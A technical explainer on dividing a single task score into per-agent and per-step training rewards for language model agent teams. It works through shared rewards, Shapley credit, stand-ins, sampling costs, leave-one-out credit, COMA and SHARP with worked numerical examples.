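# Decomposing a Task Score into Per-Step Training Rewards for Language Model Agents

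## A single score for a run of many agents and many steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a sequence were responsible for its outcome. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and language model agents present a harder version of it. In these programs, a large language model works on a task by writing text, running code and calling outside tools such as a database, and it reads each result before taking the next step. One agent may take dozens of steps, and several agents may share a task, but often the only feedback to learn from is a single score at the end.

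A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, with every response and every tool result in order. A *response* is one output by one agent, whether text, code or a tool call. The *evaluator* grades the whole run; it may be a test suite, a comparison with a known answer, or another model with a marking scheme. Its single number is the *task score*, written R and usually between 0 and 1. (The literature also says trajectory or episode for a run, and turn, step or message for a response.)

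*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) uses a small team as its example, which we will use throughout. A Planner proposes the steps of an analysis, a Database agent writes queries in SQL (the standard language for databases), and an Analyst interprets the results. Suppose the question is how long a shop's March orders typically took to arrive. The evaluator compares the team's figure with the true one and might give 1 for an exact match, 0.85 for a partly correct estimate and 0 for a failure. A score of 0.85 doesn't identify which agent, or which response, caused the loss of the other 0.15.

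### How a score changes a model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Training with rewards shifts those probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general shape of a policy-gradient update, which in the terms used here is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

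Here θ stands for the model's weights, a_t for a response, h_t for everything that came before it, and π_θ for the probability the model gave that response. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the response more likely. The size of A_t sets how far the weights move, and its sign determines whether the response becomes more likely (positive) or less likely (negative).

The simplest choice for A_t is the task score itself. But a score of 0.85 is good on a question where the team usually gets 0.4 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.95. Trainers therefore subtract a reference level, called a baseline, from the score. The difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response turned out than the baseline. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the updates and, as Lambert shows, leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the baseline does not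 depend on the response in question.

Noise also falls if each response is credited only with rewards from that point on. The *reward-to-go* of a response is the sum of the rewards from that response to the end of the run. A response cannot have caused a reward that arrived earlier, and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its course on reinforcement learning, proves that actions should not be reinforced for past rewards. For example, a run of four responses with rewards 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.25 has a total reward of 0.85 and rewards-to-go of 0.85, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.25.

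Agent training rarely starts from rewards like those. In the usual set-up, which *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states formally, only the last token of the run receives a reward and every earlier token receives zero. The four rewards are then 0, 0, 0 and 0.85. Language model training usually doesn't discount later rewards, so every response has the same reward-to-go, 0.85, and reward-to-go can't distinguish between the responses until someone divides the score among them.

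One way to do this is with a *learned critic*, a second network that reads the history so far and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage of a response is then the reward it received, plus the critic's prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 at the start of the run, 0.7 after the Planner's plan, 0.3 after a faulty query and 0.8 after the query's correction, and the Analyst's answer then scores 0.85. The four advantages are +0.1, −0.4, +0.5 and +0.05, so the faulty query gets a negative advantage even though the run went well. PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, uses a critic. The method needs an accurate critic. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls such a critic notoriously difficult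 to train, since it must turn thousands of tokens into a reliable number. The critic is also another large model to hold in memory.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline, so it doesn't need a critic. If four attempts at the delivery question score 0.85, 0.85, 0 and 0, the average is 0.425, and the advantages are +0.425 for the two good runs and −0.425 for the two failures. The original version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here also 0.425, to give +1 and −1. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a widely used variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division because it biases the gradient estimate. If all the runs score the same, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model. With or without the division,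 every token in a run gets the same advantage.

Preference training uses *preference pairs* and needs no numerical reward. Each pair contains two responses to the same history, with one marked as better. DPO (direct preference optimization), the best-known method, adjusts the model to widen the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse responses, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. For the Database agent, a pair might contain a query that correctly filters on the order date and one that wrongly filters on the delivery date.

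A *process reward model* grades the intermediate steps of a piece of work, while an outcome reward grades only the end result. Its training labels can come from people or from sampling. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method that Zhang describes, samples several continuations from a given step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A process reward model is one kind of *judge*, which here means any model or program that grades individual responses.

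### What a shared reward leaves out

Plain GRPO uses a *shared reward*, which means that every agent and every response gets the same task score. In one of the two failed runs above, the Planner's plan was sound, but the Database agent filtered on the wrong date column, and the Analyst then did careful arithmetic on the wrong rows. The update penalises the sound plan and the careful arithmetic as much as the bad query, making all three less likely. Zhang gives a larger example in which an agent calls the wrong tool on its third turn and then does dozens of things right, and the update penalises all of these actions equally.

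Winning runs have the opposite problem. Suppose that in one of the runs that scored 0.85, the Planner merely restated the question, and the Database agent ignored it and wrote a good query anyway. Both receive +0.425, so training reinforces the Planner's restating of the question. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) calls this risk free-riding, which a shared final reward can encourage because it obscures what each agent contributed.

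Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) point out in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared reward moves the weights in the right direction on average, but that each agent's update is noisy because it includes the good or bad luck of all the others. Over many runs, the empty plan appears in failures as well as in successes. If it really makes no difference, its positive and negative updates cancel, while a good query collects more positive updates than negative ones. The reason to divide the score, at least in policy-gradient training, is therefore mostly to reduce noise and the number of runs needed to average it out.

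The noise gets worse as runs get longer, though nobody has a dependable figure for how much. Zhang's back-of-envelope estimate is that, with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail score, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than in single-turn reasoning. Zhang made the same argument in an earlier survey of multi-agent training, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), but gave no rate because it depends on how noisy the task's score is and how the trainer estimates the baseline.

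A single score may be enough if the agent trains on a very large number of runs. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports training an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, with the final outcome as the only reward, and argues that this can suffice. The main experiment used about 2,690 hours of GPU time and 259,200 runs, with 32 runs for each task at each training step. The runs averaged 42.5 turns. Training with 8 runs per task did worse, but it also used only a quarter of the data, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of more runs per task from the benefit of more runs overall. A shared reward is best suited to a single agent with a large sampling budget, and much less suited to a team of agents whose runs are slow and expensive.

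### How long runs are

Runs of a few dozen turns are now common. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, measured 32,370 runs on synthetic workplace tasks such as closing a payroll or planning a field trial. The average run had 27.6 turns, 42.1 tool calls and about 84,300 tokens, and one run in twenty went beyond 51 turns. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 steps for fixing real software issues (SWE-bench), 33 for terminal tasks (TerminalBench) and 10 for bioinformatics analysis (BixBench). The longest runs reached 200 steps.

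Token counts depend on which tokens are included. Hao and colleagues count each item once. But agents usually send the accumulated history back to the model with every call, so a count of all the tokens the model processes is far larger. In the coding sessions recorded in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a single user prompt led to only 3.76 turns on average but 1.00 million tokens. The 42.5-turn runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* come to only 10,979 tokens if we count just what the model wrote.

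Some runs are much longer than these. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 large software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. The attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, including re-sent context, and the longest reached 877 million. Zhang's survey of multi-agent training puts most academic experiments at 10 to 100 steps. Moonshot has reported up to 1,500 coordinated steps and 100 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.5 system, and 4,000 steps and 300 sub-agents for Kimi K2.6. These are the company's own figures for what its systems can run, and they do not establish that anyone trained on runs of that length.

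### From score to agent to response

A team's score has to be divided among agents, which splits the 0.85 between the Planner, the Database agent and the Analyst, and over time, which splits each agent's share among its responses. A lone agent needs only the division over time, while the division among agents is enough for a team in which each agent responds once. Most teams need both. For example, a Database agent that writes a bad query and then corrects it may deserve a large share overall but still have one response worth discouraging.

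*Credit* is the part of the task score that goes to one agent or one response. Credit conservation requires all the credits to add up exactly to the score they divide. Signed credit can be negative, so training can penalise harm instead of only leaving it unrewarded. Bounded credit has a fixed limit on its size. If the Planner gets −0.10, the Database agent 0.60 and the Analyst 0.35, the credits are signed and conserve the score of 0.85.

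In November 2025, Yang and colleagues released a framework for turning a run's score into credit for each agent and then for each response. It treats successful and failed runs differently. When a run succeeds, meaning that R is above zero, the framework first divides the score among the agents by the Shapley value, which is what an agent adds to the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. A judge then labels each response as pushing in the same direction as its agent's overall contribution, working against it or doing neither, and these labels determine how the agent's credit is split among its responses. The responses' shares add up to the score and can be negative, and each share can serve as that response's reward in policy-gradient training.

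When a run fails, R is zero, so the credits would have to sum to zero. Yang and colleagues argue that dividing the score this way blurs responsibility and may punish an agent that was trying to repair another agent's mistake. For failed runs, their framework instead searches for the first response that put the run off course and pairs it with a better response to the same history. The better response might come from a corrected edit, a successful run or a person. The framework then uses the pair for preference training. In the delivery example, the query on the wrong date column becomes the worse response in a pair, and the Planner's sound plan avoids the penalty that a shared reward would have given it.

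Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual and leave empirical validation to future work. A later revision, which cites papers from 2026, still has no experimental results. It mentions three newer methods that each do part of what Yang and colleagues propose. SHARP applies Shapley credit to teams of agents, ELPO locates the error in a single tool-using agent's run and centers training on it, and CausalFlow builds preference pairs by repairing a single agent's failures.

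## Dividing the score among agents with the Shapley value

Yang and colleagues divide the score of a successful run among its agents with the Shapley value. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can share what its members produce together. Lloyd Shapley published it in *A value for n-person games* (1953). To apply it, a trainer needs the task score v(S) that each *coalition* S obtains. A coalition is a subset of the agents that stays active while *stand-ins* replace the rest. A stand-in is a fixed default behaviour, such as doing nothing or passing the turn to a frozen model. A team of three has eight coalitions, including the full team and the empty coalition, in which stand-ins replace everyone.

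### The formula and its axioms

For a team N of n agents, the credit of agent i is

$$\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The difference in square brackets is the agent's *marginal contribution*, the coalition's score with the agent minus its score without it. The fraction weights this contribution by the probability that, if the agents join the team one at a time in random order, exactly the members of S join before agent i. The members of S can join before agent i in |S|! orders, the remaining agents can join after it in (n−|S|−1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. The Shapley value is therefore an agent's expected marginal contribution when all joining orders are equally likely (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues,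 2013, *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*).

The joining order determines only which teams to compare, and doesn't affect the order in which the agents work. For the joining order "Analyst, Planner, Database", the teams are first the Analyst with two stand-ins, then the Analyst and the Planner with one stand-in, and then all three agents. In each team, the Planner or its stand-in still takes the first turn.

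Shapley proved that three axioms leave no other rule possible. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, states them formally as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The efficiency axiom there covers two ideas that most later accounts separate, which makes four:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the full team's score, provided the empty coalition scores zero.
- Null agent: an agent that never changes any coalition's score gets zero. A Planner whose plans everyone ignores is an example.
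- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit, whatever their roles and however much they write.
- Additivity (Sobolev's linearity): if the score is the sum of two parts, say 0.6 for the right figure and 0.3 for a clear explanation, then dividing each part separately and adding the results gives the same credits as dividing the whole. It also follows that the credits for a team's average score over many tasks are the averages of its credits on each task.

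All four conditions are needed to single out the Shapley value. Splitting 0.9 into three equal parts satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but an agent that does nothing still gets 0.3. Splitting the score equally among the agents that make any difference satisfies every condition except additivity. Yang and colleagues list efficiency, symmetry and the null-agent condition as reasons the division is fair, but those three alone would also permit this cruder rule.

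Shapley's paper also adopts the assumption from earlier game theory that one number per coalition describes the situation adequately. This is doubtful for language model agents. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the same subset of agents can do better or worse depending on the order in which they respond and how the system routes their messages. A fixed workflow such as Planner, Database, Analyst determines the order, but the agents' outputs still vary randomly, so v(S) is at best an average over many possible runs.

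### The three-agent example

Suppose the full team scores 0.9 on the question about March deliveries, and a silent stand-in replaces any absent agent. The Database agent alone scores 0.2, and adding either the Planner or the Analyst raises the score to 0.5. Every coalition without the Database agent scores 0 because it has no data. The three agents can join in six orders, and the table shows how much each agent adds to the score when it joins.

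| Joining order | Planner | Database | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Database, Analyst | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Planner, Analyst, Database | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Database, Planner, Analyst | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Database, Analyst, Planner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Analyst, Planner, Database | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Analyst, Database, Planner | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (the credit) | 0.183 | 0.533 | 0.183 |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For three agents, the weights are 1/3 for joining an empty team, 1/6 for joining each of the two possible one-agent teams, and 1/3 for joining the other two agents. The Planner raises the score by 0.3 when it joins the Database agent alone, by 0.4 when it joins both other agents, and by nothing otherwise, so its credit is 0.3/6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.183.

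The credits sum to 0.9, as does every row of the table, because each agent's contribution is measured from the score the team had before it joined. The Planner scores nothing alone but gets 0.183 because it improves teams that include the Database agent. The Analyst gets the same amount by symmetry. The Database agent reaches only 0.2 alone but gets more than half of the score because the other agents score nothing without it.

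### Scoring coalitions that never ran

The evaluator has scored only the full team, so the trainer has to rerun the task to score the other coalitions. Yang and colleagues propose shortening these reruns by reusing the original run. For each coalition, the trainer replays the recorded responses up to the first turn of an absent agent. After that, the stand-ins take the absent agents' turns and the active agents write new responses, with the random seeds held fixed.

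Suppose the run consisted of a plan, a faulty query, a corrected query and an answer. To score the team without the Analyst, the trainer replays the first three responses and replaces only the last. To score it without the Database agent, the trainer replays the plan, lets a stand-in return an empty table, and asks the Analyst for a new answer. To score it without the Planner, the trainer has to restart the whole run, because the Planner went first. Replay therefore saves the most work when a coalition lacks only agents that act late.

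Fixing the seed removes only some of the randomness, because a model given a different history writes different text even with the same seed. This is one of Jiang and colleagues' main objections to reruns. They argue that each removal can change the context that later agents see, and therefore their responses, which adds variance to the scores and requires more computation.

Replay can also favour agents that act early. In a team of two, for example, the Planner's plans might make no difference while the Database agent writes a correct query half the time. If a run succeeds, the full team's score is 1. When the trainer removes the Planner, the Database agent has to try again and succeeds only half the time, so the Planner appears to have helped. On average, the Planner gets 1/4 of the credit and the Database agent gets 3/4. In failed runs the same calculation would give the Planner −1/4 on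 average and cancel the error, but the framework doesn't divide the score of failed runs, so the Planner keeps the undeserved credit.

Averaging the scores from several fresh runs of every coalition, including the full team, fixes this. The Planner's credit then falls to zero, as it should. But the credits now add up to the team's average score on the task, which may differ from the score of the single run that the trainer wanted to divide.

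### How the choice of stand-in changes the credits

An agent's credit measures how much better it did than its stand-in, so a different stand-in gives a different credit. The next table shows the delivery example with three sets of stand-ins. In the first column, all the stand-ins are silent, as before. In the second, the Planner's stand-in is a template plan that works as well as the Planner's own. In the third, a small frozen model stands in for every absent agent. The full team and its answer are the same in all three columns.

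| | All silent | Template plan, others silent | Small model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent active | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Database | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Analyst | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Planner, Database | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Planner, Analyst | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Database, Analyst | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Full team | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planner's credit | 0.183 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Database agent's credit | 0.533 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
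| Analyst's credit | 0.183 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Sum of credits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Changing only the Planner's stand-in removes all of the Planner's credit and raises the other two agents' credit, while the total stays at 0.9. With the small model, the total drops to 0.6, because the credits always sum to v(N) − v(∅), the full team's score minus the score when stand-ins replace every agent. Yang and colleagues state that the credits sum to the task score R, which is true only if v(N) = R and v(∅) = 0. Their list of possible stand-ins includes a frozen reference model, which will often score above zero.

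They also define each agent's share as its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the Shapley values, and multiply that share by R. In the third column, this raises the credits by half, to 0.075, 0.6 and 0.225, so they sum to 0.9 again. The method fails when the stand-ins do as well as the team, because the Shapley values then sum to zero. If the stand-ins do better, the sum is negative, and dividing by it turns every penalty into a reward.

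This can happen with real models. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures Shapley values for four modules of a language model agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Its benchmark, CapaBench, runs each module with either a stand-in model, Llama3-8B, or the model being tested, and tries all 16 combinations. On a flight-booking task, the agent scored 19.9% with the stand-in in every module and 1.6% with the larger Llama3-70B in every module. The action module's Shapley value was −0.275. The four values sum to about −0.183, so dividing by the sum would turn the action module's penalty into positive credit.

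As the theory predicts, the unscaled values add up to the gain in accuracy rather than to the final score. With Claude 3.5 in all four modules, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%, a gain of 65.4 points. The credits were 0.038 for planning, 0.131 for reasoning, 0.442 for action and 0.042 for reflection, which add up to 0.653 and match the gain apart from rounding.

To check how much the stand-in matters, Yang, Huang and colleagues repeated their robot-cooperation test with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama3-8B. The sizes of the credits changed. When they compared the test models in pairs, the same model still ranked higher in 92% of pairs on reasoning, 86% on action, 72% on planning and 58% on reflection. Chance would give about 50%. They report an overall rate of 85%, although the four rates average 77%. Rankings were fairly stable on the modules that contribute most,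 but hardly stable at all on reflection. The choice of stand-in matters more for training than for ranking, because the size of a credit sets the size of the update.

Yang and colleagues accept that the stand-in is critical when the agents are different specialist models. A very weak stand-in makes any specialist look indispensable, and a strong or badly matched one can hide a real contribution. They suggest a minimal but valid default for each role, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table. Another option is a smaller model of the same type, so that a large chemistry model gets credit only for what it adds to a small one. A third option mixes the two, with default queries and template summaries. They don't say which is best for training, and no choice is neutral, because each defines what it means for the agent to be absent.

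### Does duplicated work earn nothing?

The Shapley formula gives equal credit to agents that can each do the same work independently, so it doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that duplicating another agent's work yields almost no credit in that case. Suppose either of two Database agents can complete a task alone, for a score of 1. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which applies Shapley credit to a group of attempts by one model, similarly proves that attempts following the same reasoning path share its value equally.

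Now suppose the task also needs an Analyst. The Analyst completes the team unless it joins first, so its credit is 2/3. Each of the two duplicate Database agents completes the team only if it joins second, right after the Analyst. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so each duplicate gets 1/6. In general, with k duplicates and one indispensable agent, the indispensable agent gets k/(k+1) and each duplicate gets 1/(k(k+1)). With five duplicates, these shares are 5/6 and 1/30, so credit for duplicated work approaches zero as the number of duplicates grows. With two duplicates, it is still substantial. The extra Database agent gets 1/6 despite adding nothing to the finished team, while the original's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/6 and the Analyst's rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

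The claim holds for plain copying, as long as the trainer reruns the coalitions. If the second agent can only repeat what the first one wrote, it has nothing to repeat when a silent stand-in replaces the first. It therefore scores 0 alone and adds nothing when it joins the first agent, so it gets no credit.

That protection disappears if the trainer computes the coalition scores from the finished run. He, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* for tasks in which the team's answer is a list of findings. A coalition's score is the score of the findings its members reported, so the trainer doesn't have to run anything again. In their example, three agents look for four true findings, and each true finding adds 0.25 while each false one subtracts 0.0625. The first agent reports two true findings. The second repeats one of those and adds a false one, and the third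 reports three false ones. The team scores 0.25.

| Agent | Scored on its own findings | Shared reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (two true) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Second (one repeated, one false) | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Third (three false) | −0.188 | 0.25 | −0.188 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the Shapley credits add up to the team's score. The two agents that reported the same finding each get half of its value, and every false finding counts against the agent that reported it. But the second agent gets its half whether it discovered the finding or copied it from the first. He and colleagues partly address this by having agents cite the messages they build on and passing half of an agent's positive credit to the agents it cites, though an agent that copies without citing still keeps its full share.

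### Cost, sampling and prediction

An exact calculation for n agents needs 2ⁿ coalition scores, which is 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. With three agents, two of the eight scores are already known, because the original run gives the full team's score and a team made up entirely of silent stand-ins scores zero. The other six require six replays for every run used in training, and several times that if the trainer averages over reruns to reduce noise.

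The usual way to reduce the cost is to sample joining orders. The trainer draws M random orders, records what each agent adds in each one, and takes the average:

$$\hat\phi_i \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i^{(m)} \cup \{i\}\bigr) - v\bigl(P_i^{(m)}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here P_i^(m) is the set of agents that come before agent i in the m-th order. The estimate is correct on average, and each sampled order gives a contribution for every agent. If the trainer reuses each coalition's score whenever that coalition recurs, the contributions in every order sum to v(N) − v(∅). Sampling error then shifts credit between agents but doesn't change the total.

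Maleki and colleagues give error bounds that hold for any finite number of samples. They criticise an earlier bound by Castro and others because it relied on the central limit theorem, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. If r is the range of an agent's marginal contributions, then an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

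With task scores between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so r is 2. Keeping one agent's error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 2,952 orders. If no agent lowers a score, r is 1 and 738 orders are enough. Yang and colleagues say that a few hundred samples are enough to rank agents stably, but they give no derivation or experiment to support this. With r = 2 and the same confidence, the bound for 300 orders guarantees only an error below 0.16, which is almost as large as the Planner's credit in the example.

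The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. In the delivery example, the Database agent's contribution varies most from order to order, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so its standard error after 300 orders would be about 0.017. Noise in the coalition scores would add to this error.

Sampling 300 orders saves nothing for small teams, though. Each order needs up to n − 1 new coalition scores, since the full team's score and the all-stand-in score are already known. For ten agents, that could require 2,700 scores, while an exact calculation needs only 1,024. Sampling starts to need fewer scores at about twelve agents. Most teams of language model agents are smaller than that, and for them the main difficulty is the price and noise of each rerun.

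A trained model can predict the scores instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses such a predictor to choose which passages to keep in a model's context, treating the passages as agents, and bounds the resulting error. The bound has one term that shrinks as M grows and another that is twice the predictor's largest error, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two predicted scores. If the predictor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the bound cannot fall below 0.1, even with unlimited sampling.

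Yang and colleagues propose training a small network to predict each agent's share directly from a run, using sampled Shapley values as training data. They expect the network to become less accurate as the agents change and suggest recalibrating it occasionally with newly sampled coalitions. They also consider full Shapley calculations better suited to late calibration than to early training. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes using a similar predictor to decide which agent to call, and it subtracts each agent's running cost from its credit. Neither proposal includes evidence that a predictor can learn credits accurately enough for use in training.

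Jiang and colleagues' method, SLIC, needs no reruns. A language model reads the finished run and traces each item that earned points back to the responses it came from. It then finds the smallest sets of agents that were enough to produce the item, and divides the points by the Shapley rule. Suppose one agent finds a key fact, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the answer from the original version. The first and third agents were enough to produce the answer, so they each get half the points and the second gets none.

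On medical questions with a three-agent team, SLIC used 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and ranked the contributions similarly (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.814, where 1 means identical order). That workflow met the conditions under which the two methods should agree in theory. In more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues found agents that received little credit but did great damage when they failed. SLIC also can't give negative credit if the marking scheme never deducts points, so an agent that misled the team gets zero at worst.

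### Choosing models and training with Shapley credit

CapaBench also tests whether choosing the model with the highest Shapley value for each module produces a better agent. The assembled agent beat the best single model on four of seven tasks, including online shopping (43.3% against 37.5%) and flight booking (67.2% against 62.9%). It tied on two and did worse on mathematics, scoring 83.8% against 86.6% for Qwen2.5-32B in all four modules. These results are more mixed than Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest when they say that combining high-value modules consistently improves performance. A likely reason is that each value measures how a model's module works alongside modules run by Llama3-8B or the same model, so the values don't measure how well one strong model's planning works with another's action.

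In a harder test, He and colleagues trained agents on the credits. Groups of four agents, all copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, searched software documentation for contradictions the researchers had planted. The team's score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported contradictions that are real) with recall (the share of real contradictions the team found). After 40 training steps, the groups worked on 16 document collections they had not seen in training.

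| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each agent's own score | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Shared reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

With a shared reward, the agents reported more contradictions, and most of the additional ones were wrong, because an agent that reports only false findings gets the same reward as one that reports true ones. With Shapley credit, a false finding lowers the reward of the agent that reported it, and precision rose well above the untrained level. The benefit was smaller in groups of eight, where precision rose from 33.9% to 49.7% but F1 rose only from 19.5% to 20.1%.

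A quarter of the reward in this experiment was the shared team score, and the rest combined Shapley credit with the transfers to cited agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Shapley rule. The task also suits the method unusually well, because a list of findings can be divided by author. A delivery estimate that depends on a plan, a query and an interpretation can't be divided this way, so scoring its coalitions would require the reruns that He and colleagues could skip. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* shows that Shapley credit gives a correct gradient whenever each of the marginal contributions it averages would do so by itself.

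## Measuring credit by removing or replacing one contribution

A cheaper rule than the Shapley value compares the full team only with teams that lack one agent. *Leave-one-out credit* is the task score minus the score the team gets when a trainer removes or replaces one contribution. For agent i in a team N,

$$D_i \;=\; v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

With silent stand-ins, the full delivery team scores 0.9, and the table shows what it scores without each agent.

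| | Team's score without it | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.183 |
| Database | 0 | 0.9 | 0.533 |
| Analyst | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.183 |
| Sum | | 1.7 | 0.9 |

An agent's leave-one-out credit is how much it adds to the score when it joins the team last. The three credits sum to 1.7 for a team that scored 0.9, so the rule doesn't conserve the score. Removing any one agent lowers this team's score by at least 0.4, and the sum includes that 0.4 three times. With two duplicate agents, the sum is too small because removing either one doesn't change the score, so both get 0.

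This method is attractive because it needs only n re-runs for a team of n agents. The delivery team needs three instead of six, and a team of ten needs ten instead of 1,022.

### Difference rewards and COMA

The idea is older than language models. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer asked which individual rewards would lead a large group of learning agents to a good result for the whole system. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* proposes one answer, the "wonderful life utility", which is roughly how much the system's score would change if the agent had never existed. Researchers now call rewards of this kind difference rewards. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines them as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent, which is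 an older name for leave-one-out credit. The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an action that raises the agent's reward raises the team's by the same amount.

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), compares an agent's action with the agent's own usual behaviour instead of with its absence:

$$A_i \;=\; Q(h, a) \;-\; \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(h, (a_{-i}, a')\bigr)$$

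Q(h, a) is a learned critic's prediction of the score when the agents take the joint action a in situation h. The sum averages that prediction over every action agent i could have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take it, while the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed. In StarCraft battles, where the agents controlled individual units, COMA trained faster than other actor-critic methods for teams and performed better by the end of training.

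COMA and leave-one-out credit use different baselines. Suppose the Database agent writes a correct query 70% of the time, and the team then scores 0.9. Otherwise it writes a faulty query, and the team scores 0.2. COMA subtracts the average score, 0.69, so the correct query gets +0.21 and the faulty one gets −0.49. Leave-one-out credit with a silent stand-in subtracts the team's score with no query, which is 0 here, so the two queries get 0.9 and 0.2. The difference between the queries is 0.7 under both rules, but leave-one-out credit still rewards the faulty query because it is better than no query.

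COMA sums over every action the agent could have taken. This is feasible for a StarCraft unit with a short list of moves, but a language model has too many possible responses to list. Methods for language model agents therefore either remove a contribution, as difference rewards do, or sample a few alternatives to it.

### SHARP: masking one worker at a time

SHARP, the method of *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), takes the first route. Its full name begins "Shapley-based", and the paper presents its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the credit is plain leave-one-out. Training works as follows:

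1. The trainer runs each question eight times. In each run, a planner splits the question into subtasks and hands each one to a worker, which searches the web or runs code. One model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, plays every role with different prompts.
2. The evaluator gives the final answer 1 or 0.
3. For each worker, the trainer masks that worker's contribution in the recorded run, obtains a new final answer and scores it. The worker's credit is the original score minus the new one, so it is +1, 0 or −1.
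4. The planner gets the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, times a constant.
5. Each agent's reward is 0.9 times the task score, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus 0.1 times a grade for the validity of its tool calls. SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards across the eight runs.

In a successful run, a worker with flawless tool calls (a grade of 1) gets 1.9 if the answer would have been wrong without it and 1.0 if it made no difference. In a failed run, a worker gets −0.8 if masking it would have made the answer correct. When scores are either 0 or 1, credit can be negative only in failed runs, so SHARP doesn't penalize any harm that the rest of the team repaired. The planner also gets no penalty for calling a harmful worker, apart from its share of the failed score.

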